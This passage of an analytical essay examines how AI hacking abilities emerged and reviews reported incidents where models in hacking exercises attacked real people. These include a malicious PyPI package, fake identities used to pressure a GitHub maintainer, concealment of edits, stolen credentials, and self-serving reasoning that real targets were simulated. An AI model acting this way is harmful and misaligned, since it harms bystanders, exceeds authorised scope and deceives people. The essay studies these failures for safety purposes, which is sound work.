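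Their point about choosing between answers is weaker than it looks. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 20%, then 25%, then 30% as it grows, while the most probable wrong option stays at 28%. The probability of the right option rises steadily, but the model's score on the question goes from 0 to 0 to 1. If many questions change from wrong to right at about the same model size, the score on the whole test will jump.

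Even if Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo are right about every jump, they have shown only that certain abilities were more foreseeable than they seemed. Those abilities could still be untargeted, because a model can improve smoothly at something nobody aimed at. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict text, and it learned to add, whether its progress was gradual or abrupt.

Smooth curves also give only limited help with foresight. They can help predict an ability only if somebody has already thought of the task, written a test for it and chosen a score that gives credit for partial success.

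Sometimes the abrupt score is the one that matters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about what a score means for mastery of a task, not only about its mathematical form. A burglar who learns a safe's ten-digit code one digit at a time makes steady progress, but can't open the safe until he has the last digit. For judging danger, it is therefore more useful to measure whether a model can complete a harmful task than how close it is, although measuring partial progress gives an earlier warning.

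### Predicting an ability before it arrives

By 2025 most researchers who wrote about emergence treated the criticism as important but incomplete. In their 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues still present emergent abilities as one of the most interesting results of making models larger, but note that others dispute how sudden they are. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on one score and rises smoothly on another. The answer depends partly on how "emergent" is defined, but the practical question is whether anyone can predict what the next model will do.

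Some jumps in ability are real no matter how the test is scored. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, processes text through a stack of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Anyone who knew how many layers the task needs could easily predict this kind of jump, but nobody has worked out that number for writing a persuasive letter or breaking into a server.

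*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain these jumps. The paper also notes that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had allowed for some genuine jumps. Still, a change in a small model's vocabulary is very different from a new ability that could hurt someone.

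In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) present loss as a more useful tool for prediction. They compared models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text from the same collection, and found that models with equal loss performed equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, then improved. This happened with continuous scores as well as all-or-nothing ones.

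Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer learns that models start to solve a certain kind of puzzle when their loss falls below 2.2. If the developer predicts from a scaling law that its next model will reach 2.1, it can expect that model to solve such puzzles. But it can learn the threshold only from a model that has already crossed it. Du and colleagues therefore say that nobody can predict these abilities just by extending the results of models with higher loss. Their method can predict when later models will gain an ability, but not when the first one will. It also assumes that the text, tokenization and model design stay the same, which is rarely true from one developer to another.

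The size a model needs to gain an ability can also fall. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and improved only much larger ones. Shortly afterwards, another team got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions. Small models may therefore lack an ability only until somebody finds a better way to train them, so it would be rash to treat them as safe because they lack it now.

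All this work concerns abilities that come from pre-training. Developers have since put far more effort into reinforcement learning, in which they choose the tasks a model practises. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes how reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of use have enabled models to carry out tasks with many steps, and to shift from following procedures to planning strategically. It is less clear that such abilities are accidental, because a developer who rewards a model for solving hard problems is aiming at something close to planning.

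### The study behind "no existential threat"

A different objection reached a much wider public in August 2024, when the University of Bath issued a press release titled *AI poses no existential threat to humanity*. According to the release, new research had shown that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and are therefore "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". The research was a study by Sheng Lu and colleagues, including Harish Tayyar Madabushi of Bath, and was led by Iryna Gurevych at the Technical University of Darmstadt.

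In the study, Lu and colleagues asked whether abilities that seem emergent come from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, language models can answer questions about social situations although nobody trained them to, and earlier researchers had concluded that the models knew something about social life. After thousands of experiments, by the university's count, Lu and colleagues attributed such results to a mixture of in-context learning, memory and skill with language. In their view, the models had become better at following instructions but had not gained a separate ability to reason.

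This is a reasonable scientific claim, but the two universities described it differently. The headline of TU Darmstadt's press release, *LLMs* (2024), says that complex, independent thinking is "not (yet) possible after all", while the Bath version has no "yet". GZERO Media's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?* later presented it as a finding that models can't grow smart enough to kill us all, "to put it bluntly". But Gurevych said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all" and recommended studying other risks, such as fake news.

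Tayyar Madabushi (2025) argues in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* that a model working from examples has no autonomy, because it needs clear and explicit instructions for anything beyond the most obvious tasks. He concludes that, since the experiments found no emergent reasoning, there is no evidence that language models pose or will soon pose an existential threat.

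Explaining an ability as in-context learning doesn't show that the model lacks it. A model that uses in-context learning to write a convincing fraudulent letter has still written the letter. In-context learning is also untargeted in the sense used here, because the pre-training objective rewards only the prediction of the next token. So if Lu and colleagues are right, one very general accidental ability accounts for what seemed to be a long list of separate ones.

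The argument also assumes that results from older models hold for newer ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), dates the arrival of reasoning models to late 2024. Lu and colleagues published in August of that year, so they can't have tested these models, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The University of Bath nevertheless predicted in its press release that larger models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills".

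The evidence has gone against that prediction. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model a program's source code and a one-paragraph prompt. The prompt amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program" and did not explain how. The model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years.

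The flaw was in code that tracks which pieces of a message have arrived. The code checked where a range of data ended but not where it began, which is normally harmless. A second mistake could crash the machine, but only if the same number was both below one limit and above another. The model worked out that an attacker could make the code treat both conditions as true by choosing a starting number about two billion away from the expected one, which would cause the arithmetic to overflow. Working this out is hard to describe as following explicit instructions.

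A supporter of the Bath argument could reply that a person still set the task. That is correct, and it is the part of the argument that has held up best. A model's parameters don't change while people use it, so it can't teach itself chemistry, and none of the tests described so far shows a model deciding to hack something without a prompt. But a model that needs an instruction can still do things the instruction doesn't cover, because an instruction usually states an end and leaves the means open. A person had told the agent that opened files on Australia's Medicare portal to research public spending.

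Later models gained stronger reasoning after their developers used reinforcement learning to train them for it, which is consistent with Gurevych's statement that people can control a model's learning "very well after all". These models are strong evidence against the claim that complex reasoning was out of reach, but weaker evidence that it arrived by accident.

### Where the hacking ability came from

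Hacking is a good test of all three meanings because it is plainly dangerous and several organisations have measured it for years. It also involves two different skills, finding a vulnerability (a weakness in a program) and writing an exploit (code that uses the weakness, for example to take control of the machine).

Anthropic's account of where these skills came from has changed over time. Its *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) described Claude's skill at hacking contests as a by-product of making generally useful assistants. But it said Anthropic had then assigned researchers to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities, to help people who defend computer systems. The researchers avoided work that mainly helps attackers, such as developing advanced exploits and malicious software.

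Claude Mythos Preview followed six months later. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and attributed them to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. Researchers had previously had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, try to turn vulnerabilities it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

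In another test, the researchers ran models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. They graded the worst crash the models caused from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control of the program. Opus 4.6 got no higher than tier 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten programs, all with the latest security fixes.

Because of the word "explicitly", Anthropic's sentence would still be true if the model had practised finding and patching vulnerabilities, as Sonnet 4.5 had, and learned to write exploits as a side effect. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that the improvements that help a model patch a weakness also help it exploit one. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* made a much stronger claim, reporting that Anthropic "didn't train" the model on security-related tasks.

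Beren Millidge, a researcher who works on post-training, suspects something more deliberate. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), he guesses that Mythos Preview was the first model to get serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks themselves. He calls this highly speculative and says he has no inside information, but he gives several reasons:

- It is much easier to check whether an attack has worked than to carry one out, so a program can score the attempts automatically.
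- The internet offers an enormous variety of free software to practise on.
- Anthropic already had the necessary harnesses and closed environments from training Claude to program, and its safety tests had given it experience with hacking tasks.
- The model improved hugely at hacking, substantially at programming and less in most other areas. In Millidge's experience, a spike in one ability usually means that somebody trained for it.

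The first three reasons show that such training would have been easy, which is some evidence that it happened. The spike is weaker evidence than Millidge suggests, because a model's success rate at writing exploits can rise much more than the skills behind it. An exploit takes several steps and usually fails if any one of them fails. If an exploit takes ten steps, and a general improvement in programming raises a model's reliability on each step from 60% to 92%, the chance that the whole exploit works rises from 0.6% to 43%.

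AISI's tests show the same effect with real figures. The institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22. The average improved only moderately, but Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it at all.

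This makes Anthropic's explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because targeted training on exploits could produce the same figures. A list of the tasks used in the model's reinforcement learning would be far better evidence than any test score. Millidge also thinks that models have a lot of unused capacity, which reinforcement learning is very good at bringing out. If so, the two accounts are closer than they seem, because general training would have supplied most of what the model needed and practice at hacking would have made it usable.

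Millidge expects open models, whose parameters anyone can download, to reach similar levels within a year because the method is easy to copy. In July 2026 AISI found that open models trailed the leading models in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. This fits his forecast but doesn't show whether he is right about the training, since general improvements in programming also spread between developers.

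Other developers have openly aimed at parts of this ability. Fast Company Middle East reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. So "untargeted" describes the hacking ability of early models well, but for current models it applies at most to writing exploits, and the evidence for that is a developer's brief statement about its own training. A company that trains a model to find vulnerabilities so that people can fix them should expect the model to become better at attacking too, even if the company doesn't want that.

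### Whether anyone saw it coming

Several groups have tried to measure how quickly hacking ability grows, using task lengths much as METR does for software. AISI, for example, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports similar work by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security experts for comparison.

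| Who made the estimate | Type of task and period | Doubling time of task length |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, in November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months |
| AISI, in February 2026 | Hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, from METR's results | Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

Task length grows almost threefold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and almost sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months. So within three months, AISI had roughly doubled its estimate of how fast models were improving. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and that it can't yet tell whether they are exceptions or the start of a new trend.

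The similar figures for hacking and for software in general modestly support Anthropic's explanation. If hacking ability came mainly from special training, we might expect it to grow faster than programming ability, and so far it hasn't clearly done so.

These trends are rough. AISI's set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the set can no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI's simulated networks also have no defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The results show that models can attack small, weakly protected networks once they have access. AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network.

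*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, independently estimates how surprising Mythos Preview's hacking ability was. It combines about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

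The evidence that Mythos Preview is better at finding vulnerabilities is mixed. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to it, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so some of the increase may have come from more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

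So some people did foresee models that could hack. Anyone who followed the trend in 2025 would have expected much better hacking in 2026, but not that exploits would start to work reliably so soon. Those seven months matter to a company that was counting on them to repair its software.

Hacking ability did not go unnoticed either. AISI has tested models for it since 2023, when they struggled with beginners' exercises. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's hacking skills before releasing the model, and restricted access because of them. Testing is supposed to work this way, but it did not stop models from later breaking into real companies' systems during tests.

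People did repeatedly underestimate their models' abilities, though. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Sonnet 4.5 found new vulnerabilities in 5% of the programs in one test when it had one attempt at each, and in more than 33% when it had thirty. A tester who gave it only one attempt at each program would have greatly underestimated it. Repeated attempts also revealed impressive skill in models several generations older. AISI limits how much text a model may process in its trend measurements so that it can compare old models with new ones, and it says the results therefore understate what the models can do.

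How people use a model can matter just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex* describes how Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer, used an earlier OpenAI model in December 2025 to study a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. He first asked the model to identify the flaw from its repair, but this failed. He then tried many more prompts, refining them as he went, and the work led to three previously unreported vulnerabilities. The model was the same throughout, and someone who had stopped after the first few prompts could reasonably have concluded that it lacked the ability.

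A model can also improve between tests without getting a new name. AISI first found that Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second simulated attack, on industrial control systems. A later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10, up from 3. A company that had based its safeguards on the first result would have been relying on a limit that no longer existed.

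Testers have also watched hacking more closely than any other ability. They could notice these errors because they could repeat existing tests, try longer time limits and compare the models with experts. Nobody has examined most of what a language model can do that closely, so we can infer little from the good record on hacking about how many other abilities have gone unnoticed.

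## Whether disregard for people needs a goal of the model's own

A model's ability to hack does not explain why it would hack a stranger when nobody asked it to. It might do so to pursue a goal of its own, as in the older arguments. But a user's task could be enough if the model gives too little weight to the people affected by how it carries out the task.

These explanations predict different behavior. An agent with a goal of its own would sometimes stray from its task or keep going when it had a chance to stop, while an agent that was merely too focused on its task would do harm when that helped finish the task and would stop once the task was done.

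The best evidence comes from two hacking exercises in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and companies. Researchers have since replayed parts of both exercises many times under altered conditions.

### The package and the false identities

Both exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a fictional organisation's computers to retrieve a hidden piece of information (the flag). A set-up error had connected Anthropic's exercise to the internet. Within its first 70 actions, Mythos 5 decided to reach its target by putting a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It spent most of the run's nearly 1,900 actions trying to get the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

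Anthropic believes the 15 outside systems that installed the package all belonged to security firms, which open new packages in closed environments to inspect them. One firm's system leaked login details, and the model used them to get into that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out.

AISI's exercise took place in late July 2026. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 first tried the intended methods and failed. It then mistook a stranger's project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for part of the network it had to attack.

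According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the model then researched the project's maintainers, submitted malicious code, and created several false identities to pressure one maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people messages and files, some of them harmful. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says people's vigilance narrowly prevented harm in several cases.

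Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise's scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%).

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept calling the internet a simulation. It has since withdrawn that account and says it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its beliefs. It now blames the models' biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and what it calls their recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

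### Replaying a run with different evidence

A model's only record of a run is its context window, so researchers can cut a transcript at, say, action 67, put everything before that point back into the window and let the model continue. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, it may attack in some replays and not in others. The share of replays in which it attacks estimates how likely the attack was at that point.

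Next, the researchers change one thing, for example by adding a sign that the target is real, and replay the same stretch. If the model attacks less often, the sign affected its behavior. This is close to an ideal test for indifference.

Another language model makes up the results of the agent's actions, so nobody outside the simulation is at risk. But the invented results may look wrong in ways that affect the agent's behaviour. The replayed model starts with its earlier misbehaviour in its context window, and agents tend to copy their own recent conduct, as Arike and colleagues found in their investment fund experiment. Language models also graded most of the outcomes, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

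When a long run fills the context window, the harness replaces the full record with a summary of the work so far. In a variation on the method, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI edited this summary just before the model submitted its malicious code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions about its situation.

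### Evidence that counted in only one direction

Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run, the copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. In 72% of its actions, the reasoning described the result as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't mention whether the result was real or simulated. For example, when the security firms' systems installed the model's package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

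As the run went on, the model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked it about this. Soon after the model had settled on the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went out, although signs that the internet was real had kept appearing.

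Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested. In one, the model noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All 15 kinds led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real.

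Honest mistakes would probably have gone in both directions. Hägele and colleagues looked for hidden goals in errors that consistently go in one direction. The errors here do too, but they favor finishing the assigned task rather than some further goal.

Biased reasoning can have the same effect as indifference. Recall the agent that needs a dataset by tonight. It scored each plan as P − λH, where P is the chance of success, H the harm, and λ the weight the agent gives to harm. Suppose it must also judge whether the server it could break into is real. If it puts the chance of that at q, the score becomes

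score = P − λqH

Suppose breaking into a server works 95% of the time and does 5 units of harm if the server has a real owner, while asking permission works 30% of the time and harms nobody. An agent scores each option as its chance of success minus λ times the expected harm, where λ is the agent's regard for people. Asking permission therefore scores 0.30. An agent with a λ of 0.20 asks if it is sure that the server is real, because breaking in then scores 0.95 − 1.00, or −0.05. If it puts the chance at 50%, breaking in scores 0.95 − 0.50, or 0.45, and it breaks in. At 5%, it would ask only if its λ were above 2.6, which is 13 times as high.

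Someone who sees only the break-in can't tell whether λ or q is too low. Replays can help, because researchers can raise q and see whether the model acts differently. Anthropic did this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the package. With evidence that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one replay it wrote that it was looking at either the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

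That looks like a low λ, but a model that writes that its target might be real may still think the chance is a few per cent. When the researchers asked directly whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the share of replays in which it agreed rose only from 10% to 17%, which could easily be chance.

The model's answers to follow-up questions also suggested that it was adjusting its stated odds to suit its plan. It once put the chance that its target was real at 5%. A researcher reminded it that it had also said it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. It called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and cut the figure to 1–2% or less. In 56% of such exchanges, the model withdrew its admission that the target might be real and claimed to be certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. It was also about twice as likely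 to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not see.

Researchers can also try to read what a model represents internally, but the results are suggestive at best. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, 44 showed an internal signal that the setting was real. The tool used for these readings sometimes produces made-up details, and Anthropic treats the readings as inconclusive. Before it found either incident, though, Anthropic had reported from similar analyses that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, with internal signs that it was aware the actions were transgressive.

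### Momentum

In another set of replays, Anthropic inserted a message telling the model that it must not touch any systems except those named in its task. The effect depended heavily on how recently the message had arrived.

| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

An instruction that nearly always worked when it had just been given lost more than half its effect after the model had acted on its own for three turns, even though nobody had withdrawn it and it was still in the context window. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in both the Opus 4.7 incident and the incident with its internal research model.

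Anthropic's October study found momentum in the GitHub case too. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. According to Infobae, its rate fell to 13% when, before the attack began, researchers edited the model's internal notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real.

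The drop from 83% to 13% is hard to reconcile with a model that gives people no weight at all. Harm strongly affected the model's choices before the attack began and barely affected them afterwards. Neither λ in the formula nor the usual idea of a goal accounts for that change. An agent pursuing a goal would be expected to weigh a new drawback at the hundredth step much as it would at the first. Momentum requires only a record of what the agent has been doing, such as the 15 quarters of profits that kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 seeking profit after Menon and colleagues had changed its instructions.

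The record in the context window also seemed to affect what Mythos 5 claimed about the world. During the PyPI run, the harness twice replaced the full record with a summary. After the second replacement, the share of answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from near zero to about 40%, although the model and its task had not changed. The first replacement had no such effect, so summarizing the record doesn't reliably make the model acknowledge harm more often.

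### Why a plain statement worked in one study and failed in the other

In another condition of the PyPI replays, Anthropic added one line to the latest result the model had received, stating explicitly that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line added, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated route instead.

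Järviniemi and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They made up to 16 edits to Mythos 5's summary, some suggesting and others stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. It took about four edits on average before Mythos 5, when asked, usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every replay.

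Part of the explanation is probably the information's position in the context window. Anthropic's line came last, and the researchers followed the model for only a few turns. AISI's edits were scattered through a long account of earlier work that still led up to the attack, and the model then had up to 50 turns to carry it out. If a direct order loses half its effect in three turns, a fact some way back in a summary could easily lose nearly all of its effect.

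But position can't fully explain the difference, because Anthropic's October warning that the model's actions could harm people was also in the model's notes, and it cut attacks sharply. AISI's edits supplied facts from which the model could have inferred this harm. It did so when asked, but often didn't during the task. Across the models in AISI's experiment, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Stating the harm outright may therefore have made the difference, but this is a guess, because the studies differ in other ways, including which attack they replayed. It does fit Anthropic's results with the internal research model, which stopped in every replay once researchers had written into its reasoning that the target was real.

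Finally, Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the 16 edits, and Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The prohibition added little information about the maintainer, but it did more to stop the attack than all the information about whom the attack would hurt. The researchers note that people usually put such limits in the instructions, not in a summary, but they still find the three attacks concerning.

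### Permission counted for more than harm

Claude Opus 4.7 provides a clearer case, because it did not mistake its target for a simulation. It had spent about 1,800 actions failing to find its flag when it came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. In its reasoning, it called the site real and counted 433 real users, but it attacked anyway. When Anthropic asked it in replays whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had given that authorisation, it admitted every time that nobody had. Without being asked, it questioned its permission in 1.5% of replays.

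Anthropic then varied the evidence about the company and the evidence about permission separately.

| What the researchers added | Replays with any action against the company's site | Replays with changes, scans or attempts to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a real business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
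| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already regarded the company as real, so the record could hardly have given it new information, and the second row is weak evidence of indifference. In the other rows, which are more informative, Opus 4.7 restrained itself when somebody with authority objected, and a message from its own operator worked best. This kind of obedience protects a bystander only if the operator has thought of the bystander in advance. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope.

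The internal research model took more care but still did harm. After its assigned target shut down, it spent roughly 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy. It broke into several neighbouring systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. This might have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when the researchers had replaced the company's name with an invented one.

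Even a low rate might have been enough in the end. If each stretch of ten actions gives the model a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it stops at some point in 200 actions is

1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 68%

However, if whatever kept the model going in one stretch of work also keeps it going in the next, it may never stop. Anthropic doesn't know whether it would. Either way, the company whose systems the model has entered has an intruder for as long as the model continues.

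Anthropic changed the instructions so that the same model could end the task without penalty if something in its environment had failed. In every replay, the model then quit within four turns of finding its target gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it, and it went on to break into a stranger's system. Models that had their own use for what they were stealing would be unlikely to quit or try to.

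### Other models in AISI's simulations

AISI also gave Mythos 5's edited summary to other models, so that they took over an attack Mythos 5 had prepared. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often went ahead with the attack even though, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. The six were Mythos 5 itself, three other Claude models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, possibly in part because it more often suspected that it was being tested.

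The size of this gap between what the models say and what they do depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic. A model that inherits someone else's half-finished attack is also under unusual pressure to finish it, as Menon and colleagues found with inherited investment decisions. The result shows that models from several companies can be drawn into continuing an attack someone else began, but not how often they would start one themselves.

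AISI built 100 simulated scenarios, each with a hacking challenge and a chance to attack the software of people uninvolved in the challenge. It ran eight recent models in them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues had left Astra out of the replays because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. In September 2026, The Next Web had reported on an earlier account of AISI's simulated tests. In those tests, a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's hacking filters completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

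Astra's figure of 29.2% is difficult to interpret. A model that correctly recognises a simulation harms nobody by attacking the people in it. But Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated when they were real, so a model's claim to be in a simulation can be a correct judgement or just a convenient one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that it is in a simulation. That seems right as a precaution, but it doesn't make the figure an estimate of what Astra would do to real people.

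### What each side can claim

A good deal of the evidence here supports the view that language models don't have lasting goals. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. UK AISI attributes the GitHub attack to the model's persistence in trying to solve the challenge. Everything the models stole or faked was useful for finding a flag, and they mostly stopped when given a new instruction to stop.

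The GitHub case is a little less clear-cut. Mythos 5 concealed what it had done from the maintainer and other GitHub users, though no one has reported that it concealed this from its testers. One agent also left public messages that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these, so an aim did pass from one run to another, through a website instead of a file of notes. But the aim was still to solve AISI's challenge, and an agent given a different prompt would presumably have had no use for the accounts.

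If this account is right, the incidents also show that a model's lack of lasting goals does little to protect people. One model invented people to mislead a real person while pursuing a goal that was not its own. Omohundro's chess robot gathered resources because they would help it play chess, and Mythos 5 looked for money because it needed a phone number. The reasoning about what would help achieve a goal is the same whether the goal lasts a year or a short time.

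Sceptics reply that the models were told to break into something, which most people do not ask of them, and that AISI pressed them to keep trying. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes AISI's instructions as including "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". They also note that AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable without going out of scope. The models also ran without safeguards that would normally have blocked much of this behaviour.

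These points make the incidents a poor guide to how often an ordinary user's agent will hurt somebody, but they are weaker as excuses for what the agents did. A locksmith hired to test a company's doors would not assume that the neighbours' doors were included, even if the company forgot to rule them out. AISI reports that in some runs the agent went out of scope even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

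The claim that the models thought it was all a simulation is stronger, and it may explain most of what the internal research model did. It is false for Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was real, and doubtful for Mythos 5. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes Mythos 5 ruling out one method early on because real-world harm was "completely off the table". Later in the same attack, the model wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and kept going. Infobae adds that it described the maintainers as part of the simulation and other users in the same conversation as real people.

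Evidence from OpenAI suggests that a model can behave this way without an instruction to hack. Anthropic believes that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack anything. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six further cases of its models acting in ways it had not intended. In the most relevant case, a model used an exposed key, a secret code that gives access to a service, while answering a routine question. The agent that opened files on Australia's Medicare portal had only been researching public spending. Neither task called for an attack, and in both the model took access that nobody had granted it because the access helped with the answer.

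These acts were minor compared with the GitHub attack. A model needs a fairly high λ to hold back from small harms like accessing a forbidden file or using someone else's key, so we would expect to see many such acts for every elaborate deception. OpenAI found these by searching its own records. Users' agents leave records too, but few users have the time or the tools to search them for a stranger's key.

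A tendency to finish a task without regard for other people can recur without being a goal. Someone who sees lasting goals as the real danger could argue that this is a lesser problem, because agents that stop when the task stops can be redirected, and even the agent that left accounts for later agents to reuse did so for the same challenge. That is a real difference from the catastrophes Bostrom described. But the tendency appeared in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside a test.

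## Whether training leaves models indifferent or teaches them to care

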